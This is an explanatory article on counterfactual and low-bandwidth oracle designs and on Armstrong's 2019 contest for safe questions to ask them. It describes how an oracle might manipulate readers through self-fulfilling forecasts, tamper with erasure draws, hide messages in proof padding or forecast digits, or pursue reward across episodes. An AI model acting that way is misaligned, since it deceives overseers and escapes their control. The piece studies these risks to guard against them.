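# Choosing questions for a counterfactual oracle, and the 2019 contest that asked for them

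## How a counterfactual oracle works and what it is rewarded for

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, considered oracles as a way to use an AI more capable than people while limiting what it can do, and found that even this narrow role raises hard problems of control. A counterfactual oracle, a later variant, earns reward only on rare, randomly picked occasions when nobody reads its answer and a machine scores it. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2018) described the design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, which was first posted in 2017 and also circulates as *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The reward restricts what people can usefully ask, and in a 2019 post, *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions.

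The design responds to a problem with rewarding an oracle for accuracy. People act on the oracle's answers, so an answer can bring about what it predicts. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong imagines the owner of a company that makes a hundred thousand dollars a year asking a capable AI for next year's profit. The AI answers zero. The owner concludes that it has foreseen some disaster and closes the company, so the profit is zero. Had the AI answered ten million, the owner might have cancelled every ordinary project and put all the money into the one gamble that could pay that much, and the gamble might have succeeded. In either case, the AI would have been rewarded for an accurate answer. An AI that is rewarded for being right and can model its readers well enough could do this without any ill will.

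Armstrong worries that a routine stock-market predictor would gradually learn to give such answers, though he does not expect it to hit on them suddenly. People always adjust a little to a forecast, so the AI would learn which forecasts they adjust to most reliably and get better at steering people from there.

### One run of the oracle

Suppose the same owner has a counterfactual oracle and asks it what the company's profit will be over the next twelve months. The oracle computes a number and writes it to a sealed store that no person can see. A random device makes a draw only after the answer is stored. The draw has a small probability, set beforehand by the designers at, say, 1 in 100, of producing an *erasure*.

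In the other 99 cases there is no erasure. The system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, whatever the answer was, and the owner reads the number. The owner may close the company, expand it or ignore the forecast. None of this can affect the reward, which is already fixed.

If an erasure occurs, the owner learns only that there will be no answer this time, and runs the company for a year without one. At the end of the year, the accounts show the actual profit, which is the ground truth used to judge the oracle's answer. An automatic scorer takes the hidden number from the store, compares it with the actual profit and issues the reward.

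An *episode* is one such run, from the question to the last moment the oracle can receive reward. An *erased episode* is one in which the erasure happens, and a *read episode* is one in which people see the answer.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, restated the scheme in machine learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In his version, an erasure means that the system has selected the current episode for training. The oracle commits to its answer before the random draw, so if it cannot predict the draw, it cannot give one kind of answer in training and another in use.

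Feedback is slow when erasures are rare. At an erasure rate of 1 in 100, an owner who asks one twelve-month question a year would wait a century, on average, for the first scored answer. Designers can raise the rate, but then people lose more of the answers they asked for.

### The reward formula

Armstrong and O'Rorke's rule fits on one line:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer and F is the quantity it has to predict, which is still unknown when it answers. S is a scoring rule, a formula that turns an answer and an outcome into a number. E is the event that an erasure happens. The indicator I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not, so the score does not count in any episode where the answer is read. R is the reward.

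The choice of S matters even before anyone worries about manipulation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters can never expect a better score than the one they get by reporting what they believe. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Squared error is the standard example. For a yes-or-no event, write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the forecast and square the result; lower is better. Take an event whose true probability is 0.7:

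- A report of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- A report of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

In general, the expected error is 0.21 plus the square of the distance between the report and 0.7, so reporting a number that is too high or too low increases it. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the average penalty would be 0.42 for a report of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a report of 1, so the best policy would be to claim certainty.

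Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast does not influence the outcome, but an oracle's forecast easily can. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper, and they prove that without it the classical rules generally fail to draw out correct forecasts.

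*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how badly things can go when a forecast affects what it predicts. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. After publication, the actual probability of a run is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Only forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are exactly right once readers have seen them. The table gives the expected squared error of these three forecasts and of a fourth, that a run is certain.

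| Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The score is the same for a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. Announcing that a run is certain scores best, even though the announcement makes a run only very likely and is therefore slightly wrong. Changing the scoring rule would not fix this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper rule, some situations have exactly one honest forecast and another forecast that scores better.

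The indicator I_E removes the trouble by restoring the missing assumption. The oracle's expected reward is

𝔼[R] = P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − P(E)) × 0

where 𝔼 stands for an expected value, P(E) is the probability of erasure and the bar means "given that". The second term is zero, so read episodes drop out. P(E) is a fixed positive number that the answer cannot change, so it scales the reward without affecting which answer is best. What remains is the expected score given erasure. Now let S be minus the squared error, so that higher is better. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

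𝔼[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (𝔼[F | E] − o)²

The first part is the variance of F when nobody reads the answer. The oracle cannot reduce it, because an unread answer has no effect on F. The second part is zero when o = 𝔼[F | E] and positive otherwise, so the best answer is 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. For a yes-or-no question, where F is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", this is the probability of "yes" under the same condition.

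In the company example, the owner will carry on as usual and make about $100,000 if nobody reads a forecast. In a read episode, an answer of zero would still frighten the owner into closing the company, but the oracle gets no reward whatever it answers. In an erased episode, the company stays open and the accounts show a profit of about $100,000, so an answer of zero scores terribly. The oracle therefore loses reward by choosing an answer to steer the owner, and gains nothing in return.

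*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing causes and effects as a graph. For an ordinary oracle, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The paper's example is a trusted prediction that a stock will be worth nothing in a week, which could bankrupt the company and so earn the oracle full reward. A counterfactual oracle's reward does not depend on the real state of the world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

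*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to achieve the same separation, using a predictor that learns from a fixed body of data and never from the consequences of its answers. A counterfactual oracle does learn from events that happen after it answers, but only from those its answer had no chance to affect.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

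Half of the contest concerned a second design from Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must pick its answer from a short list. People read the answer before anyone scores it, so the oracle still has an incentive to make its predictions come true. The design protects people by limiting how much information a single answer can carry. Choosing from a list of 1,000 entries conveys about 10 bits, roughly two letters of the alphabet, which is too little for an argument or a set of instructions. *Contest* gives the example of a funder choosing among many research teams. The funder asks the oracle which team to support, picks a second team at random, and rewards the oracle if the funder judges after a year that the oracle's choice did better. Since the oracle may name any entry, the list should hold only options that people could safely act on.

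### What the design assumes

The argument from the formula holds for the counterfactual oracle only if nobody, including the oracle, can influence the draw and the oracle cannot predict it. With squared error, the reward is zero at best and usually negative in an erased episode, but always exactly zero in a read episode, so an oracle with any power over the draw would gain by preventing erasures. Adding a large constant to S would only make it prefer erasures instead. In an erased episode, the answer must also stay hidden until the scorer has finished, because it can affect F again if anyone sees it earlier.

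The scorer must also be impossible to manipulate. Wei Dai's version uses an automatic system that only measures the distance between the oracle's output and the recorded outcome, and the oracle must not influence the recording.

Finally, the oracle must aim only at its reward in the current episode. An oracle that also valued later rewards could use its current answer to get easier questions later. *Contest* therefore requires both designs to be *episodic*, which means that people run the oracle for one episode, ask it nothing more until the episode ends, and give it its reward by then. The formula shows which answer earns the most reward, but the design also assumes that training would produce a system that pursues only that reward. Wei Dai lists this assumption among the problems that the design leaves open.

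### Two demands on a question

A question for a counterfactual oracle must be one for which F will have a definite value by the end of the episode, in a form that the automatic scorer can compare with the answer. A question about next year's profit easily meets this requirement. Everitt and colleagues mention one that does not: which climate policy would leave the earth healthy in 100 years? Someone could follow the advice and check the result, but the reward would arrive a century later.

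The answer must also be useful to someone who reads it, even though it describes a world in which nobody did. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because anyone reading the answer already knows that its premise is false. Heitzig's example, in which a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, gives a rough measure of the difference this makes. In the model, the chance of success is 0.4 if the founder and the investors hear nothing, so a counterfactual oracle would report 0.4. Once they read that figure and adjust their effort and money to it, the chance falls to about 0.31.

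The gap does no harm when the outcome does not depend on who reads the forecast, and for some other questions it is the reason to ask. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who want to know about a coming danger hope their own response will prove the forecast wrong. They need to hear what would happen if nobody had warned them.

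## The 2019 contest: rules, entries and prizes

Armstrong ran the contest in the comments under a single forum post. *Contest* asked for questions that were both safe and useful, meaning ones that would let people get information from an oracle without adding to the risk. Entries were accepted until 31 August 2019 had ended everywhere in the world.

The opening date is less certain. *Bounties (closed)*, a list of past prize offers on LessWrong, the forum where Armstrong posted, dates the post to 31 July 2019. But a newsletter of 8 July links to it, so the contest was probably open by early July, and 31 July may be the date of a re-posting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit where Armstrong was a research associate, announced the offer in its *August 2019 Newsletter* on 6 August.

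Armstrong set aside $350 for the best question to ask a counterfactual oracle and $350 for the best question to ask a low-bandwidth oracle. The other $300 was for entries that did not win, mainly "innovative and interesting ideas that don't quite work". Armstrong also promised exceptional rewards to anyone who opened up a new category of useful questions.

People could enter as often as they liked. Each entry had to be a separate comment that began with the word "Submission" and named the design it was for. Armstrong asked entrants to explain more rather than less, because writers tend to overestimate how clear they are to others. He suggested describing the physical setup, what the oracle would be trying to predict or maximise, and what people would do if they never saw the answer.

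He posted three sample entries, vouching for their format but not their quality:

- **Google's share price (counterfactual).** The oracle predicts the price a month ahead. In an erased episode, its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual price, and the programmers do not put the question to any oracle again for a month.
- **The best of a thousand companies (low-bandwidth).** The oracle names the company whose value will rise most in percentage terms over the week. At the end of the month, the programmers rank the companies by percentage increase, and the loss is the rank of the one it chose. Meanwhile they invest in that company discreetly, to raise money for AI safety research.
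- **The most surprising friend (low-bandwidth).** The oracle picks the friend who will surprise Armstrong most in the coming fortnight. Armstrong decides who did, and the loss is 0 for the right friend and 1 for a wrong one. He put the oracle's influence at about three bits, enough to choose among eight friends.

The sample question about companies mistakenly pairs a week's gain with a ranking made at the end of a month. If the ranking covers the whole month, an oracle that only maximizes its score will name the company it predicts will gain the most over that month, regardless of the question's wording.

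### A rule added after the first entries

After seeing some of the first entries, Armstrong added a rule. Entrants had to decide how long each episode would last and how to calculate the outcome. The oracle could run only once per episode, and anyone who wanted several oracles to work on the same problem had to explain why that would work. If the true outcome was still unknown when the episode ended, someone had to estimate it.

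One entrant proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle which of several private prison companies would have the lowest reoffending rate, weighted by harm, over the next four years. Prisoners released near the end of that period might not reoffend until later, so the entrant put the scoring at the end of year eight. The question gives the oracle a definite list, a deadline and a formula, but under the rule nobody can ask the oracle anything else for eight years.

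### Entries with no way to score them

With six days left, Armstrong (2019) warned in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* that some entrants had clearly not understood how the two designs worked. He reminded them that every question needed an automated way to check the answer.

The clearest failure was an entry that asked only "What is good?" The entrant hoped that an AI whose highest goal was to find the nature of the good would stay on course as it improved itself. But an oracle learns only from its score, and a commenter pointed out that scoring its answer would require already having a definition of "good".

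Another entrant proposed asking the oracle for an ordered list of the questions people should ask it, reasoning that only the oracle knows what it knows. Replies pointed out that a low-bandwidth oracle needs a list of options to choose from, which the entry didn't provide, and that the entrant hadn't explained how to reward a counterfactual oracle for a list that nobody sees. Another commenter objected that a hostile oracle could use its list to set up later questions in its own favour, which would defeat the purpose of running it for one episode at a time.

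One commenter submitted twelve questions for the low-bandwidth oracle, including whether safe superintelligent AI is theoretically possible, which direction of AI safety work is best, whether unaligned AI will kill us, and how to win the prize. Armstrong replied that none of them could be used, because a low-bandwidth oracle needs a list of answers to choose from. Some might work for a counterfactual oracle if they were changed, but they would be highly dangerous if it could write anything.

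His objection does not quite fit the question of whether safe superintelligence is possible, because "yes" and "no" already make a list, but the question still lacks a way to score the answer. Someone building a safe superintelligent AI during the episode would confirm a "yes", but nobody building one would not confirm a "no", since it might still be possible later. An oracle that expected no such success within the episode would therefore have no incentive to give the true answer. An entry on why humanity has found no sign of aliens had the same problem. The entrant supplied a list of well-known explanations and argued that a false answer would match observations less and less well over time, but set no date for the comparison, so no episode could end in a reward.

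A question can be unsafe even if the oracle can only choose from a short list of answers. One entrant suggested asking whether to release an AI that its makers were already convinced was aligned. A commenter replied, "Don't let it control you with a single bit," and said the entrant was treating the oracle as a trustworthy AI with a poor output channel. There was no obvious way to reward the oracle for judging correctly, and the makers would act on whatever it answered.

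Some entrants proposed promising the oracle a later reward instead of giving it a score. In the most elaborate version, people would put a copy of the oracle on a spaceship that could no longer send or receive messages, delete every other copy, and only then read its advice. If the advice proved valuable, they would one day find the ship and give the oracle resources in proportion to its help. The entrant hoped this would make the oracle want friendly AI to succeed, since an unfriendly AI would not keep the promise. Armstrong answered by repeating the new rule that the reward has to arrive by the end of the episode.

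A subtler mistake was to give the counterfactual oracle a score that depends on people using its answer. One entrant wanted it to draft a nuclear arms agreement and proposed rewarding it for the number of countries that signed. In an erased episode nobody reads the draft, so no country can sign it, and the score would be the same whatever the oracle wrote.

### What to assume about the oracle

Even a well-posed question depended on assumptions about the oracle. One participant asked whether entrants should assume that the problems of mesa-optimisers and distributional shift had already been solved. Mesa-optimisers are trained models that pursue goals of their own, which may differ from the goal set in training. Distributional shift occurs when a model is used in situations unlike those it was trained on and its behaviour changes. Armstrong replied that entrants could assume the problems were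 solved or unsolved, depending on what their suggestion was for.

The participant then asked how capable the oracle would be, and whether the world would contain many other AIs almost as capable. Each design had only one main prize, so Armstrong might pass over a good entry just because he found its assumptions unlikely. He declined to specify either. He said the ideal entry would combine huge benefits and complete safety with minimal assumptions, but a very effective idea that assumed little might win, as might a "fantastically effective" one that assumed more.

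Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a deeper objection in the discussion of an entry by a user called evhub, who wanted to train an oracle to match the answers of a person who could consult it on subquestions. Wei Dai wondered whether the oracle might adjust its answers to the subquestions to make the main answer easier to predict. According to *Contest*, he and Christiano discussed for several rounds which actions would benefit such an oracle, until Christiano said that this felt like a "doomed game".

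Christiano wanted people to reason from selection, arguing that training could produce a model with a certain property and will find one that has it. He did not want them to reason from incentives, arguing that a model trying to earn reward will have the property because that is the best way to earn it. For example, he rejected the argument that since manipulation does not raise the reward for the episode, the model will not manipulate. The basic argument for the counterfactual oracle is similar to this.

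The two kinds of argument can lead to different conclusions. Christiano suggested assuming ordinary training, which picks the model that has predicted best so far, counting only erased episodes. Suppose there have been fifty such episodes and two candidate models gave the same answers in all of them. One optimises only for its score in the current episode. The other optimises for all the reward it will ever get and would steer its readers if that increased its total, but it has not yet had a good opportunity. Both models have the same record, so the data give no basis for picking the safer one. evhub similarly argued that, on the training data, it would be almost impossible to distinguish an oracle that optimises only for its own reward from one that gives equal weight to the reward of its copies.

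Wei Dai asked whether this was an argument against the contest's setup, since Armstrong seemed to be inviting entrants to reason from incentives and would presumably reward those who did it well. Christiano answered that it was an objection to reasoning from incentives, and that the objection was stronger when the incentives differ from what training would select under a plausible objective.

They also disagreed about how much detail an argument from selection needs. Wei Dai objected that treating selection as picking the most accurate model ignores regularisers, the penalties developers add to keep models from merely memorising their data. Christiano thought these made little difference, because adding a penalty is much like searching a smaller set of models. But when two models fit the data equally well, as in the example of the fifty episodes, the penalty may determine which one is selected.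 Anyone arguing from selection would then have to show that the penalty favours the safe model.

evhub was more pessimistic. Anyone who expected to have to train an agent into being a counterfactual oracle was "already screwed", he wrote, because most mesa-optimisers would care about more than the erased episodes. One entrant did try to tackle the problem directly, by requiring the oracle to convince a proof checker that it was really trying to maximise the reward its makers had specified. If it failed, it would have no influence on the world. The entrant did not explain how to express that property in a form that a proof checker could test.

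### The prizes

Armstrong announced the awards on 17 June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* and apologized for being so slow to grade the entries.

| Recipient | Prize | Awarded for |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | $350 | Best questions for a counterfactual oracle |
| Wei Dai and William_S | $350, shared | Best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle |
| cousin_it | $150 | Finding the "bucket chain" flaw in oracles whose prediction periods overlap |
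| evhub | $50 | Using oracles for iterated amplification, the scheme with subquestions |
| Paul Christiano | $50 | A critique of evhub's idea |
| Gurkenglas | $25 | Using oracles to see how predictable history was |
| romeostevensit | $25 | A schema of issues around oracles |

Armstrong thought the best counterfactual entries used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work, by having it report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. He found Wei Dai's suggestions of this kind the most useful, and awarded Wei Dai the prize for any one of them. He also wrote that Christiano's critique had improved his understanding of both Christiano's approach and his own.

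Of the $300 for entries that did not win, $200 went to cousin_it and Christiano, in both cases for finding problems. In a comment on the August reminder, Wei Dai had suggested that this contest and others like it reserve some prize money for good comments. Entrants already had a reason to criticise their rivals, but people who had not entered were not paid for spotting a flaw. Wei Dai also thought it unfair that someone could make an important contribution through criticism alone and get nothing. Armstrong called the suggestion a good idea.

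Gurkenglas, whose entry was the most abstract of the winners, asked for a graph of how well the Solomonoff prior would predict the records of human history as it worked through them. The Solomonoff prior is an idealised predictor that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. The curve should flatten as bad hypotheses drop out. If it soon became a straight line, the predictor might have found the laws of the universe and be simulating it. A flatter stretch during the Cold War would suggest that it had learned to predict no nuclear war, perhaps because a world destroyed by one would have left no such records. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so a scorer would have no exact result to compare the graph with. Armstrong called the idea fascinating but did not know how to make it work precisely.

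romeostevensit's contribution was a set of notes on questions in general. It described a question as a template with a blank for the answerer to fill, and sorted questions by what they ask for, such as the details that vary from case to case, the features that stay the same, or causes and effects. It distinguished a prediction, which gives a future state, from an explanation, which gives a more compact account of causes than people had before. It also suggested asking whether a question was malformed and how to put it better. One of its questions bears directly on the low-bandwidth design: how do hackers widen a restricted stream of bits?

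### The two low-bandwidth winners

Armstrong did not say why he preferred the two winning low-bandwidth entries. In both, the oracle only indicates where to look, and people do the looking themselves.

Wei Dai's entry, "Pre-Crime 2", asks where to find evidence of the most serious crime that is under way or being planned. Each possible answer combines map coordinates with a type of place to search there, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search that place and, if they find enough evidence, carry out a more intrusive search of whoever it implicates. The oracle's reward depends on how serious a crime the second search uncovers. Wei Dai described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps one meant to reduce threats to humanity's survival.

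The list of answers is long for a low-bandwidth oracle. Dividing the earth's land into squares ten metres across gives about 1.5 trillion squares, and allowing ten types of place for each gives about 15 trillion possible answers. Choosing one conveys about 44 bits, compared with about 10 for a list of a thousand, but the oracle is unlikely to talk anyone into something with a map reference. Because the crime must already exist, at least as a plan, the oracle has limited ability to cause what it predicts, though a search could provoke a violent response that then counts as the serious crime. The scheme rewards the oracle for what the police find, so it depends on the police reading the evidence correctly.

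A similar entry, "Bug Finder", applied the same method to software. The oracle names a location in the code and a type of bug, experts search there for that type, and the reward depends on how serious a bug they find. In both cases the evidence is hard to find but comparatively easy to check once someone knows where it is.

William_S's entry, "Plan Criticism", starts from a plan to build an aligned AI. People first list lines of thought about what might be wrong with it, including open questions, possible failures and criticisms. The oracle picks one, and the researchers pick another at random. They spend a fixed period thinking about both and then judge which was more useful. A line of thought that exposes a fatal problem counts as very useful. The oracle earns its reward if the researchers judge its choice more useful than the random one.

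People write every item on the list, so the oracle can only direct their attention. With a hundred items, its answer carries fewer than seven bits. The judges can compare the oracle's choice with a random one, as in Armstrong's example of funding research teams. But an oracle that chose at random would win about half the time, so it would take many rounds to learn whether the oracle was any good.

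The weak point of William_S's scheme is that judges who know which line of thought the oracle chose may take it more seriously and get more out of it for that reason alone. Another entrant saw this problem in a scheme for ranking a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge they would yield. In that scheme, a program stores the oracle's ranking and picks three experiments at random. Researchers carry them out, and a panel of experts ranks the results before anyone sees the oracle's ranking. William_S's scheme could use the same precaution, with a program giving the researchers both lines of thought without revealing which one the oracle had picked.

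Hiding the choice would not stop the oracle from favouring ideas that merely look insightful. In a similar entry, the oracle picks the paragraph of an alignment proposal most worth further study. Its author admitted that the oracle would maximise "apparent insight rather than actual insight". A commenter replied that this would remain a problem until someone could measure actual insight.

Both winning entries rely on human judgment for the score, even though Armstrong's reminder had called for an automated check. Human scoring works only for a low-bandwidth oracle, because people read its answer before the scoring anyway.

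## Writing a question that can be scored by the deadline

Before asking a counterfactual oracle anything, people have to settle five things:

1. the quantity, defined so narrowly that two strangers checking the record would write down the same number
2. the source that will report it
3. the date on which the scorer reads that source, which ends the episode
4. the scoring rule
5. what people will do in the meantime if an erasure hides the answer

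Armstrong's sample question about Google's share price, in *Contest*, touches on nearly all of these, but a scorer would need more detail. The quantity is the price in a month's time, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, has two classes of listed shares, their prices change throughout the day, and splitting each share into twenty would cut the price by 95% without changing the company's value. "The closing price of Alphabet's class A shares on the last trading day of next month, adjusted for splits" leaves little room for dispute and also supplies the date. The source can be the exchange's price file, which a program can read without help.

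Armstrong's scoring rule is squared error, so the best answer is the expected price. Suppose the shares stand at $100, with a 10% chance that news doubles the price and a 90% chance that it stays the same. Under squared error, the best answer is $110, even though the price will be either $100 or $200. Under absolute error, the best answer would be $100. Both answers are legitimate, but readers need to know which one they are getting.

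For the fifth step, the programmers don't put the question to any oracle for a month after an erasure, while everyone else trades as usual. This step takes more thought when the outcome depends on the people asking. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. After an erasure, somebody still has to give the treatment and record the result, or the scorer will have nothing to compare with the answer.

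People who test AI forecasters write questions in much the same way. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) give each yes-or-no statement a rule that names the deciding source. One question, dated 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics settles it with its release of 13 August. The question specifies the first estimate because statisticians revise their figures. The horizon runs to the day the figure comes out, so it was six weeks even though the quarter was already over on 1 July.

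### Events with a date

Ground truth is easiest to arrange when somebody will report the outcome by a known date anyway. One contest entrant proposed giving the oracle every question on the forecasting site Metaculus that was due to resolve before a chosen date. The oracle returns a list of question numbers and forecasts. In an erased episode, its score is the number of Metaculus points those forecasts would have earned. The site's question writers have already done most of the work of specifying quantities, sources and dates. It does no harm if the points also depend on how other forecasters did, because nobody has seen the oracle's forecasts in an erased episode, so the oracle cannot change the other scores.

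The weakness of this entry is that the site already publishes forecasts, and an oracle could do well by copying them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model that looks up the crowd's current forecast will trivially match human accuracy, and recommends measuring how much better a system does than the crowd. Subtracting the crowd's score from the oracle's would not change the oracle's best answer, but it would show the owners whether the oracle was worth asking.

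Another entrant, a former Good Judgment Project forecaster, proposed a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether two countries will sign a peace treaty. The oracle gives a probability for each, and its reward depends on its Brier score, the average squared error. After an erasure, people determine the outcomes without seeing the probabilities. Then they uncover the probabilities and calculate the reward.

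That last step undoes the protection because people read the answer before the reward is set, so an oracle could gain by influencing them. It could do this by encoding a message in the percentages. A hundred whole-number percentages can carry about 666 bits, enough for 140 letters of the alphabet. To prevent this, people can enter the outcomes and have a program compute the Brier score and issue the reward before anyone sees the probabilities.

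The same entrant warned that a question's wording can miss what the asker wants to know. Good Judgment forecasters were once asked whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most of them expected no lasting peace and gave a low probability, but the countries signed and the treaty broke down two days later. An oracle with a perfect score would have predicted the signing, which wouldn't help someone who wanted to know about peace. Asking whether a treaty will have held for a year is closer to what people care about, but the answer comes later. Vague wording doesn't solve the problem either, because an oracle asked whether a country will be "safe" in the asker's own sense of the word has to predict the asker's opinion.

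A third entry used a citizens' assembly, in which people picked at random study a proposed law over several meetings and then vote on it. The oracle predicts how many votes each version of the law will get, and its score drops for every vote it gets wrong. The entrant based the idea on Ireland's 99-member assembly, which considered abortion and published its ballots. The entrant hoped such forecasts would approximate what a society would think if it had the time.

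Someone who only wants to know the winner can ask for the most likely version and its probability. A scoring rule from Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper elicits both. In the rule's simplest form, the oracle names a version and a probability o, and scores 2o − o² if that version wins and −o² if it does not. If the version's true chance of winning is p, the expected score is 2op − o². This is highest at o = p, where it equals p², so the oracle does best by naming the version most likely to win and giving its true probability.

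AI systems trained without any erasures already answer dated questions about as well as the best people. Metaculus runs tournaments between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. The ten best bots together trailed the professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 that summer, far too small to show that the professionals were better. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs that public ranking, reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts in that comparison date from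 2024, so it relies on extrapolation.

Even forecasting agents that match the best people make large errors. On 287 questions, Wang and colleagues' best agent had a mean squared error of about 0.17, against 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time. The leading agents were as accurate as market prices on the questions that had them. *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous Dominus, compared entrants on ForecastBench with the market prices they had received. Of the 527 forecasters on the site, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain across so many tests. An oracle at today's level of skill would therefore add little on questions that already have a busy market.

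### Records that already exist

One entrant avoided the wait by using results from an experiment begun five years earlier, in which researchers gave 100 mice with cancer various treatments and recorded how long each one lived. The oracle has to write a program that estimates a mouse's survival from a plain description of the animal, its cancer and its treatment. After an erasure, an automatic checker runs the program on all 100 mice and scores it for accuracy and brevity. The entrant added brevity to stop the oracle from submitting itself as the program.

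The score can arrive within minutes, and no one who reads the answer can change how long the mice lived. The checker could even score the program in every episode and show people its answer only afterwards. Erasures are useful when people want the answer before the truth is known, but here they can wait a few minutes for the score.

However, the records must be new to the oracle. An oracle that had somehow seen the results could write a program that just lists them, which would be useless for the next mouse. A penalty on length would hardly discourage this, because a table of all 100 survival times takes up about 125 bytes if they run up to 1,000 days.

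Wang and colleagues face the same danger when they ask AI agents to answer questions as of a past date and score the answers against outcomes already on record. The agents can search the web, so a separate AI model screens each page for later information. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. The screening model reviewed a sample of 3,087 pages again with more effort and found 14 that had got through and appeared to disclose later information. Filtering web pages can't remove what the agents' own models learned in training, so the questions must also be newer than those models.

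Old records are also limited as training material because no forecast by the oracle ever influenced them. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a model trained on such data might learn to predict either the world as it will be once people have read the forecast or the world in which they have not, since both fit the data equally well. Erasures give the model examples from situations where people would normally have read the forecast and acted on it.

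### Answers a machine can check

Several entrants suggested asking the oracle for proofs. One chose a famous open problem, perhaps one of the Millennium problems. The oracle would write its proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and would lose a point if the checker rejected it. The system could pick at random among several checkers to keep the oracle from exploiting a bug in one of them. Another entrant proposed a score of 1 for a correct proof, 0 for running out of time, and minus infinity for a false proof. That penalty is too harsh because an oracle with the slightest doubt about its proof or the checker would do best to let the time run out.

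As with the mice, the truth does not depend on what people do, and the score comes quickly. The risk is that the text might also contain a hidden message. One participant assumed that a correct proof in a formal language would have no room for one, but Armstrong replied that he could easily hide one by adding extra lemmas and steps. A checker verifies only that each step follows from earlier ones, so it accepts steps the proof does not need. The order of the lemmas can also carry information. Ten lemmas that do not depend on each other can go in 3,628,800 different orders, so choosing one conveys almost 22 bits, and a long proof offers many such choices. Every correct proof earns the same reward, so an oracle that pursues only its reward gains nothing from adding a message, but one with some other goal could add it without losing any reward.

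Gurkenglas proposed requiring the oracle to give the shortest proof and to prove to the checker that no shorter one exists. People would never see that second proof. This removes the padding, but it may be hopeless in practice because the number of shorter texts to rule out grows exponentially with length. There may also be several shortest proofs, and the choice among them could still carry a few bits of information. Another commenter suggested putting all possible proofs in a fixed order and requiring the lowest.

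The entry on data compression proposes a milder version of this remedy. The oracle receives a string of data and must write a program that prints it exactly. Failure brings a large penalty, and success earns a reward inversely proportional to the program's length. Adding a 100-byte message to a 1,000-byte program would reduce the oracle's reward by 9%. A similar bonus for short proofs would discourage padding, and no one would have to prove that a proof is the shortest. The bonus would not affect choices that leave the length unchanged, such as the order of the lemmas.

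AI systems of 2026 produce machine-checked proofs without any of these precautions. A checker can grade every attempt immediately, so developers don't need to hide answers from people to train on them. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, as Alexander (2026) recounts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but AI went on to solve one. The oracle entries add a way to limit the non-mathematical information a proof can carry.

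### Outcomes that come too late

Many of the outcomes people most want to know about will not happen before any reasonable deadline. Armstrong's rule then requires an estimate by the end of the episode, usually a proxy that can be measured by then and should correlate with the real outcome.

Let F be the outcome and G the proxy. Under squared error, scoring the oracle on G instead of F changes its best answer from 𝔼[F | E] to 𝔼[G | E]. Suppose G is the forecast that well-informed people will make on the deadline. If their forecasts are right on average, the two expected values are equal, so the best answer stays the same. If their forecasts are 20 points too low, the oracle's answer will be too, even if it could predict F more accurately. An oracle scored that summer against the forecasters' estimate for the Millennium problems would have scored best by reporting about 5%, whatever its own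 estimate of the outcome was.

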